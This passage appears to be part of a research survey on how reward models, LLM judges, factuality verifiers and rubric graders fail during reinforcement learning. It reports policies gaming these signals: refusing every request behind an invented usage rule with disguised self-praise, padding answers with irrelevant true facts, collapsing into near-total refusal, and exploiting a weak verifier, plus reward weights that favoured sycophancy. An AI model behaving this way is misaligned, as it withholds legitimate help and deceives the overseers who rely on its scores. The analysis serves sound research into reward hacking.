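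Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained two reward models on labels from the same large labeler, one set produced with a short prompt and the other with detailed instructions and written reasoning. The short prompt led to the more accurate reward model, at 77.9% against 74.2% on held-out human preferences. But evaluators preferred the policy trained with the other reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The labeler's own accuracy matched this preference, at 78.0% with the detailed prompt and 76.1% with the short one. With only two policies, this could be luck.

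### Labels that miss whether an answer is right

In *HRLAIF* (2024), Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent traced a loss of quality to the labeler. They used ChatGPT to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. Human evaluators preferred the policy's answers to the original model's, with a win ratio of 58.1%, but the share of answers that met basic requirements for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 62.9% to 58.3%.

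The policy's answers had become more detailed and better presented, which won comparisons when both answers were acceptable. The added detail also introduced more wrong reasoning and made-up facts. People checked samples of 500 labels for each type of prompt and found that ChatGPT had picked the right winner 78% of the time on open questions, but 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would get about 50%. ChatGPT tended to favor the more detailed and attractive answer even when its result was wrong.

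Li and colleagues repaired the labels for those two types of prompt. ChatGPT now checked each answer's final result against a known solution, and every correct answer automatically ranked above every wrong one. ChatGPT compared the reasoning only when both answers were correct, and two wrong answers counted as a tie. Label accuracy rose to 82% on multiple-choice questions and 80% on mathematics. Li and colleagues also added about 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a harmless rewrite. The policy trained on the new reward model met the requirements 65.0% of the time, and its win ratio over the original model was 56.9%.

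This is good evidence that the labels were at fault, because the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. The reward models were also equally accurate, each predicting about 85% of the held-out labels in its own dataset, so their accuracy didn't reveal that one set of labels was much worse than the other.

The human evaluation used only 240 prompts, however, so the original loss amounts to 11 answers and the difference between the two trained policies to 16. Only four of those 16 were multiple-choice questions, one was a safety prompt and none was a mathematics problem. The other 11 were in categories where the labels had not changed, such as summaries and classification. Either the reward model learned from the repaired labels to reward correctness more in general, or some of the recovery is chance. Standard benchmarks support the first explanation. After 360 training steps, the average score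 on four of them had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the original labels but had not fallen with the repaired ones.

Explicit instructions do not always keep a labeler's preferences out of its labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had language models rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They then fitted a reward to the rankings as a weighted sum of 89 separately scored criteria. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weights rewarded it. Because the weights were visible, they could find and reverse this incentive, and the models they trained afterwards were much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. In another experiment, they started from gender-biased labels, and ordinary reward models, whose scores don't come with a list of weights, largely reproduced the bias.

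A reward model can also have a flaw that isn't in its labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping half of them leaves pure noise, yet the resulting scores correlated with length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. A researcher who found this bias might suspect that the labeler prefers long answers, even though random labels reflect no preference.

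A reward model can also inherit flaws from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) scored every word in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favored words like "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words like "freedom". The pretrained models already differed in this way, and the difference remained when the reward models were trained on identical data. A researcher can test whether a flaw comes from the labels or the base model by training a reward model on the same labels from a different base.

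### When the labeler also checks the result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built a chain in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, was both the labeler and the reference judge. As the labeler, it gave a score from 0 to 9 to each answer in a set of about 164,000 examples, all written by a pool of other models. Judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, learned to predict these scores. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

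Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges to imitate the labeler's reasoning, then used GRPO to reward scores close to the labeler's.

Training against non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the labeler's score for them rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the labeler's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. It also fell at all four strengths of KL penalty tried with the largest judge and the Llama policy.

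Comparing the two scores amounts to a swap test in which the labeler replaces the distilled judge. Since the labeler gives these outputs low scores, it would presumably have labeled them correctly if they had been in the judges' training data. The exploited stage is therefore the distilled judge. Staleness probably contributed, because the judges were trained only on other models' answers, not on the policy's late outputs. But the reasoning judges were trained on the same answers and led to a very different result, so staleness alone cannot explain the failure. Labeling some late outputs and retraining the non-reasoning judge on them would show whether it lacked examples or couldn't learn to score such outputs correctly.

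With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the training reward also approached its maximum, but this time the labeler's score rose too. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. From these two curves alone, training would seem to have succeeded.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy consistently used the same strategy. It refused whatever the user asked for, cited a usage rule it had made up, and added text that praised the refusal and was made to look like something other than its own answer.

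The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, two far more capable models. On the hard technical prompts, where the baseline was stronger, it won only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, used similar tricks and won 90.8% of the creative writing comparisons and 86.2% of the technical ones.

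### Why two rising curves prove little

The labeler had the same weakness as the judge, so replacing one with the other did not remove the unearned reward. In one published judgment, gpt-oss-120b treats the invented rule as real, concludes that a refusal is correct, and gives the answer a 9. Its instructions already included a check for answers designed to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times, eventually targeting this exact pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

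Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference judge cannot make the two curves move apart. Their argument therefore helps only when the curves do move apart. If the curves rise together, the policy may be improving, or it may have found something that fools both judges.

The reference score can rise even if the reference judge only partly shares the weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy's honest answers score 5 out of 9, and that the reference judge gives worthless answers a 9 when they fool it and a 0 when they don't. If they fool it 60% of the time, they average 5.4, so the reference score rises as they replace honest answers, even though the reference judge catches 40% of them. The score falls only if the reference judge catches more than four in nine, or about 44%.

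A shared weakness also changes how to interpret the study's other experiments, which tested what made the reasoning judges effective. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the labeler using Krippendorff's alpha, which on their scale is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They then trained policies on each judge.

| Judge | Agreement with the labeler | Labeler's score for the policies late in training |
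|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the labeler's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the labeler's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Low |

A judge's agreement with the labeler hardly predicted the outcome. The two judges with the highest agreement, 89.7 and 89.3, led to opposite results, as did two others at 85.9 and 86.0. The agreement test used 738 examples from the same collection as the judges' training data, so it measures how a judge does on ordinary answers. An exploit that doesn't occur among those answers has no effect on the agreement score.

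For the judges with rubrics, the labeler wrote evaluation criteria for each prompt, and the judge received them both during its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised the 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning but added only two points after it, and the policies still exploited the judge.

Judges trained to reason with GRPO alone, without seeing the labeler's reasoning, also failed, as did judges trained on shorter reasoning. The 8B judge's reasoning averaged 982 tokens after training on the labeler's high-effort reasoning, 200 after medium effort and 43 after low. Policies generally received higher scores from the labeler when the judge reasoned for longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the labeler's reasoning is essential and that detailed supervision of the reasoning process may be critical.

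But "better" here means a higher score from gpt-oss-120b, and the best-scoring policy described in detail wrote worthless refusals. A judge trained on the labeler's reasoning may be less vulnerable to simple exploits, which forces the policy to find one that also works on the labeler. Or the judge may have learned the labeler's mistakes, so that any exploit that works on the judge also works on the labeler. The results fit both explanations. Measuring how good these policies are would require scoring them without gpt-oss-120b, for example with human raters.

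### An inherited flaw or a common one

It is still unclear whether the judges got this weakness from gpt-oss-120b or whether many language models have it. One experiment suggests they got it from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues also trained policies using the original 4B Qwen3 model as the judge, which had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores or reasoning. The policies quickly earned more reward from this judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only a little. So exploits that work on an untrained Qwen3 judge don't automatically work on gpt-oss-120b, and they begin to carry over once the judge has been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

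The untrained judge might still have accepted the fake refusals. The policy may have found an easier exploit first, since a weak judge probably has many.

The Arena-Hard results suggest the opposite. GPT-4.1, which judged the benchmark, had no part in training the training judges. The benchmark also used different prompts and instructions, and comparisons instead of scores. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share a weakness that other developers' models lack. Arena-Hard's other standard judge is Google's Gemini 2.5, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. Policies that started from Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, though they were trained with the same judges. An exploit that earns high scores from the training judge and the labeler therefore doesn't always work on a third model.

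Research on models' ordinary mistakes gives some reason to expect that they share weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or architecture. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 open-weight models from five families and found that mixing families makes errors less correlated but does not remove the families' shared blind spot.

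These four studies measure errors on fixed sets of questions or comparisons. Training, however, pushes a policy toward outputs that produce errors, so two judges that rarely err together on a fixed set may still both misjudge the outputs the policy finds. The studies make a shared flaw plausible, but they cannot show where the flaw this policy exploits came from.

An experiment could test whether the judge inherited this flaw from gpt-oss-120b, and it would take fairly little work because the fake refusals already exist. Researchers could score them with the original Qwen3 models and with judges from several other developers, none of which learned from gpt-oss-120b. If those judges reject the refusals, the flaw is inherited, and a reference judge unrelated to the labeler would have exposed it during training. If they accept them, a panel of models from several families would have missed the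 flaw too, and the developer would have needed a person to read some of the outputs.

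## A factuality reward that extracts, searches and verifies

The labelers and judges in the previous section mostly had nothing to check an answer against. ChatGPT preferred detailed wrong answers, and gpt-oss-120b treated an invented usage rule as real. Factual claims can be looked up, so some developers add a search engine to the reward pipeline. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) used such a pipeline to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to make fewer errors in long factual answers.

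Their pipeline is a faster version of VeriScore, a metric that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024) for evaluating finished models. It scores an answer in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines these as descriptions of a single event or state, with enough detail to identify it, that a reliable source could confirm. Advice and opinions produce no claims.
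2. Google Search returns evidence for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. A true claim for which the search finds nothing counts as unsupported, just like a false one.
4. A separate judge compares the answer with one from the original model.
5. A formula combines the counts and the judge's verdict.

Llama-3.3-70B does both the extraction and the verification. The original VeriScore code takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues send the requests in parallel, which cuts the time to less than five seconds.

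### The formula

If T is the number of extracted claims and F the number that the verifier accepts, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · 1[answer preferred]

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The first term is precision, the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim add less than the one before. The third adds μ if the judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The judge is the original 8-billion-parameter model, which writes its own answer and then compares the two.

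Chen and colleagues included the last two terms because they found that a policy trained only on a factuality reward exploited it. It is easier to produce one correct fact than 50 without an error, so the model learned to raise its precision by writing much shorter, less detailed answers. If the reward also counts correct facts, the policy can supply facts that don't answer the question. In one of their early experiments, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he is an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

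Some invented counts show how much this raises the reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a biography makes 20 claims and the verifier accepts 9. The first term of its reward is 9/21, or 0.43. An answer with one correct claim about Wildes and 24 about immigration law gets 25/26, or 0.96.

The first term rewards this padding even without the second. Adding a claim that the verifier accepts with probability q changes the expected score from F/(T + 1) to (F + q)/(T + 2), which is higher whenever q is greater than the current score. The current score is below 1, so adding a claim that is certain to pass always raises it.

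### What the ablation shows

Chen and colleagues trained the model with several versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six benchmarks of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which had no part in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
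| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward measured precision alone, the policy made far fewer errors, but its win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o, was below 50%. Adding the detail term improved both factuality measures but lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Replacing the detail term with the relevance judge raised the win rate above 50%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the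 precision-only reward. The problem returned when detail was weighted more heavily, even with the relevance judge in place.

The fault is therefore in the combining rule. A perfect extractor, search engine and verifier would still give the immigration-law answer 25/26, because every claim in it can be true. The rule counts true claims regardless of whether they answer the question, and the win rate recovered when Chen and colleagues added a term that measures whether they do.

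The same repair could have gone into an earlier stage. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) recounts that SAFE, an older metric, removed irrelevant claims before counting. Song and colleagues left that step out of VeriScore because it also removed many verifiable claims. That choice is reasonable for grading models that weren't trained against the metric, but when the metric becomes a reward, a policy can raise its score by adding irrelevant claims.

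This table does not show the loss of detail that Chen and colleagues report from their experiments. The policy trained on precision alone produced more supported claims than the original model, 30.0 against 23.5. The 1 in the denominator probably helped, because under this formula one correct claim earns only 0.5, while ten earn 0.91 and 50 earn 0.98. The average number of supported claims did fall to 17.5 in an earlier training phase, in which the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Reinforcement learning then raised it.

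The effect of the detail term is harder to explain. At the averages of the precision-only run, about 30 supported claims out of 40, one more accepted claim adds 0.0064 to the first term. With λ = 0.01, it also adds 0.0003 through the detail term. The incentive to pad was therefore only 5% stronger, yet answers had eight more supported claims on average and the win rate was 6.6 points lower. The table has one result per setting, so some of that difference may be chance. The drop from 54.4% to 45.7% with λ = 0.1 is easier to believe, since each added claim then raises the detail term by half as much as the first term.

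The relevance term may also be too small to prevent padding on obscure subjects. It contributes at most 0.1, while the padded answer about Wildes leads the honest one by 0.53. It can still decide between answers of similar precision, which is probably the usual case for questions the model knows something about. The results on Factory-Hard, the benchmark where the original model did worst, are consistent with the term being too small. The policy trained with precision and relevance raised its supported claims there from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, the largest relative increase across the six benchmarks, and its win rate of 47.1% was the lowest. The policy may have learned to state things it already knew, or some of the added claims may be padding that the relevance term didn't prevent.

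### The check with a second implementation

Chen and colleagues did not replace the extractor, the search engine or the verifier one at a time, so we cannot tell from the ablation whether the policy also exploited any of them. For the final evaluation, they used a different implementation of VeriScore with its original extractor and verifier, two smaller models that Song and colleagues fine-tuned for these tasks. They present this as partial evidence that the policy had not simply overfitted to one VeriScore judge.

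This check provides evidence that the policy had not simply learned phrasings that only Llama-3.3-70B accepts. If it had, its precision should have fallen under the other models, but it stayed more than 20 points above the original model's. However, both implementations use Google Search, extract the same kind of claim and ignore relevance, so the check reveals little about padding. For example, the policy trained on precision and detail had the highest precision under the second implementation but the lowest win rate.

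The evaluation also replaced two stages at once, and the paper does not compare the two implementations' scores on the same answers. Making that comparison at several points in training would show whether the policy was gaining reward that only the training models would give. Chen and colleagues list the lack of human verification as a limitation and cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

### Errors in the extractor, the search and the verifier

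Amatya and colleagues did measure the separate stages. They reproduced five methods for training factual models, including Meta's, and scored the results with VeriScore.

Their version of Meta's method ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run is weak evidence of what full training does. It does confirm that the exploit was available, because answers with more true but irrelevant claims received higher rewards. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without the relevance term wrote that it didn't know him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward.

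Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their numbers don't show that training made it more common. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, at the low end of the range for the methods that produced long answers.

Their measurements of the individual stages are more informative:

- **Extractor.** Two runs on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The extractor sometimes listed bare song titles as claims, or counted near-duplicates separately. Two of the paper's authors labeled 300 claims by hand, and both judged 24 of them not to be claims at all.
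- **Search.** When the verifier received passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision on biographies fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported.
- **Verifier.** Where the two human labelers agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that the verifier had accepted but only 65% of its rejections.

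Replacing web results with Wikipedia changes the search stage, but it doesn't isolate search errors. An article about Diego Suarez won't cover what garden designers do in general, so the swap also works as a rough relevance filter. This policy had also gained almost no reward in training, so the swap had hardly any unearned gain to remove.

The verifier's errors fit the diagnosis that the accepted claims are mostly true and the problem is how they are counted. They also suggest a second cause of padding: if the pipeline often rejects true claims about little-known people, a policy gets more reward for general facts that are easy to confirm. In the Wildes example, the verifier rejected 11 of the 20 biographical claims. If it was wrong about 35% of those rejections, roughly four more claims should have counted, and the honest answer would have scored 13/21, or 0.62. The padded answer would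 still have scored much higher, at 0.96. Better verification would therefore narrow the gap, but the combining rule accounts for most of it. This is a rough estimate, because the labeled claims were not a representative sample, and the human labelers saw the same kind of search results as the verifier, so they could not correct for evidence the search had missed.

None of these measurements tracks how the error rates change during training. The closest evidence comes from a bug in the released code for KnowRL, another of the five methods. KnowRL trains a model to answer short questions, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer, plus a score for the facts in the model's reasoning. Amatya and colleagues found that the code dropped a formatting tag from the text sent to the fact extractor, so the extractor found 5.3 facts per response instead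 of 11.8, and none in two fifths of responses.

Most of their KnowRL runs ended with the model refusing nearly every question. They repaired the broken extractor input, an obvious possible cause, and trained again, but the refusal rate still reached 98%. The incentive to refuse came from the reward for the answer itself. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 1. An attempt with probability p of being right therefore earns 3p − 1 on average, which is less than the reward for refusing whenever p is below two thirds.

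But one run with the same incentive kept refusals at about 0.2%. It used the paper's learning rate, a tenth of the one in the released code, and began with the supervised training phase that the paper prescribes, which had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% in an earlier test. The extractor's fault was real but did not cause the collapse. The rule responsible for the collapse did no visible harm in a 150-step run that started with few refusals. An error found by inspecting a pipeline may be unrelated to what the policy exploits, and only the second training run made that clear.

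### One point for an answer without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, changes the combining rule more drastically. It skips claim extraction and has a verifier check the whole answer against retrieved documents. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

An extra claim can lower this reward by introducing a contradiction but can never raise it, so the reward favors short answers. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time and the verifier catches every error, an answer with five claims earns 0.77 on average and one with 20 earns 0.36. Meta's precision term would give them 0.79 and 0.90. An answer with no claims earns the full point here and nothing from Meta's precision and detail terms.

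Training Qwen3-8B on VeriScore lowered the average share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Training on the binary reward lowered the share of false claims to 37.5% and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. The description of the VeriScore baseline includes no relevance judge, so the binary reward was probably compared with only the precision term of Meta's reward.

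Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewards in between, and each led to a different problem:

| Reward | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | Add irrelevant facts, or make general statements that are trivially true |
| The same, converted to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Write in a style that scored well, at the expense of helpfulness |
| Share of claims not contradicted | Make correct but less relevant statements |
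| Verifier's rating of the whole answer, 0 to 10 | Write in styles that the verifier favored |
| Binary, with a weak KL penalty | Give very short, uninformative answers |

The last two rows are the most useful for finding the exploited stage, because the same verifier model reads the same kind of evidence in both. The policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles when verdicts were on a ten-point scale, but when the verifier answered a yes-or-no question about contradictions, the policy exploited the rule, which did not account for content. Changing the verdict format can therefore move the exploit from one stage to another. The evidence for each diagnosis is thin, consisting of drops in the AlpacaEval score and a reading of the outputs, without counts of how often each behavior occurred.

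Unlike VeriScore, which counts a failed search against a claim, the binary reward counts it in the claim's favor, because documents that don't mention a claim can't contradict it. The developers collected the documents before training by searching for a reference answer to each prompt, so a policy could in principle earn the point by making false claims about things the reference answer doesn't cover.

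It doesn't seem to have done so. Chen, Asai and colleagues scored biographies with different models and evidence. The number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly dropped false claims. It still needed some protection against the incentive to say too little. In their comparison of KL penalties, β = 0.001 led to the very short answers and β = 0.003 prevented them. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used the weaker penalty, with a rule to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

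### Checking facts before training

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models on both rewards again and got weaker results. They used VeriScore's combined score, which weighs precision against the number of supported claims. On Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed the score by more than half a point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with the binary one. But precision hardly changed, going from 62.9 to 63.0 and 62.6 respectively, so the gain must have come almost entirely from the number of supported claims. VeriScore doesn't distinguish useful details from padding. The gain is also strange for the binary reward, which gives no credit for extra claims.

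Their own method, calibration-aware generation, uses VeriScore before training instead of during it. VeriScore checks each step of a model's written reasoning, and each step is labeled reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer to depend only on the reliable steps. From these examples, the model learns to label its own reasoning and to leave what it marks as unreliable out of its answer.

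This takes the extractor, the search and the verifier out of the training loop, so the policy can't try out answers on them until something false or irrelevant passes. The rewriter is also unlikely to add padding, because its instructions forbid new information, and GPT-5 found 96% of 1,000 rewritten answers fully supported by the original answer and reasoning. Precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 on Qwen3-8B and from 62.9 to 70.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. However, VeriScore both labeled the training data and graded the results, so if it consistently accepts some kind of false claim, the models may have learned to keep such claims and the evaluation would have counted them as correct.

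*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) does the searching before reinforcement learning rather than during it. The team samples eight answers to each question from the original model, checks their claims against Wikipedia, removes duplicates and unimportant items, and turns the remaining supported claims into a checklist. During training, one part of the reward measures how much of the checklist an answer covers. Facts about immigration law would earn nothing from that part unless they were on the list because the original model's answers had included them. Another part is the average score that a small reward model, trained on the checked claims, gives to all the claims in an answer. Padding can still raise that average. Because the small model is not given any evidence, its mistakes can come from the search, from the verifier that labeled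 its training data, or from its own learning.

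## Rubric criteria scored by a verifier

Unlike a factual claim, which someone can look up, a rubric criterion usually concerns what a good answer should contain. A reward based on a rubric can therefore go wrong at either of two stages. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested for each failure separately.

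Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained it on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics that language models wrote. All the weights in these rubrics are positive, so the reward formula from the warfarin example reduces to

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier accepts the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

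The four main runs covered two domains with two verifiers each, and all other settings were the same. GPT-4o-mini was the weak, cheap verifier and gpt-oss-120b the strong one. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained policy, the verifiers compared with the panel's majority vote as follows:

| Verifier | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
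|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The error columns show shares of all verdicts, which understates how often the verifier accepts unmet criteria, since only those criteria can produce false positives. The panel gives the untrained policy about 25% of the rubric weight in medicine and 30% in science. If the policy meets similar shares of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepts about 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science. Its Youden's index J is then just under 0.6 in both domains, which would be safe under Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors.

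### The same rubric with a different verifier

Every 25 training steps, the training verifier and the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward leveled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the two rewards stayed close together throughout.

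A rising training reward can combine real improvement with exploitation. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria, which the training verifier accepts at one checkpoint after rejecting them at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Here is an invented example:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier before | Verifier now | Panel members who reject it |
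|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Accepts | Accepts | 3 |
| B | 4 | Rejects | Accepts | 0 |
| C | 3 | Rejects | Accepts | 3 |
| D | 2 | Rejects | Accepts | 2 |

Criteria B, C and D are newly credited, with a total weight of 9. Of these, the panel unanimously rejects only C, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. The panel also rejects criterion A, but it doesn't count because the policy already had credit for it.

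With GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

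A rise in the share of credits that are wrong is better evidence of exploitation than the share itself. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini rightly accepts about 18% of all criteria and wrongly accepts 10.3%, so about 36% of its credits are wrong before training. The first measured rate of 39% is therefore close to what its ordinary errors would produce, while 65% is far above it. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives 18%, in the middle of its medical range. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that stronger verification reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but a flat rate near 18% may reflect only ordinary errors. The estimate fits less well in science, where it gives 44% for the weak verifier and 17% for the strong one.

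The rate could also rise without more exploitation. Once a policy has learned most of what it can learn without exploitation, fewer of its new credits are deserved, so a constant number of wrong ones makes up a larger share. But a shortage of deserved credits would not explain the weak medical run, where late in training the panel's reward fell slightly while the training reward rose.

The runs also serve as an ablation, since each policy trained with a different verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the medical policies on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Replacing the weak verifier raised the final score by about four points, although the policy trained with the weak verifier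 still finished above its starting score. There was only one training run per configuration, but the pattern held in two domains and at three policy sizes, which is good evidence that the policy exploited the weak verifier.

As with Liu and colleagues' judges, a verifier's agreement on fixed answers only roughly predicts how well it will work in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same policy on the same science prompts with different judges. A classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. In *QUBRIC* (2026), which also kept the rubrics fixed, a judge from Anthropic's Sonnet series rewarded longer answers, so more of the policy's outputs reached the length limit.

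### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three types:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the verifier accepts an answer that meets only some of them, as in the warfarin example.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The verifier credits a claim that the answer never makes, or accepts a claim without the explanation that the criterion requires.
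- **Imprecise matches (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point in the criterion.

Training with GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as training with gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of types was nearly the same and barely changed during training or between domains. These policies seem to have produced more near misses of every kind, whereas Egashira and colleagues' policies settled on a single trigger word.

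Mahmoud and colleagues think the stable mix of errors suggests general limits of rubric verification, but it may partly reflect how they sorted the errors. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, described each error in one sentence that began "The verifier failed because it" and left out the topic. A smaller model then sorted the sentences. This procedure assumes the panel was right, and it may make different errors look alike.

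In 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joined two or more requirements and the verifier checked only some of them. The grading instructions already required it to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part. Splitting such criteria, as suggested for the warfarin rubric, might therefore prevent many of these errors.

### How reliable the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which scores passes and fails separately and weights them equally.

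| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

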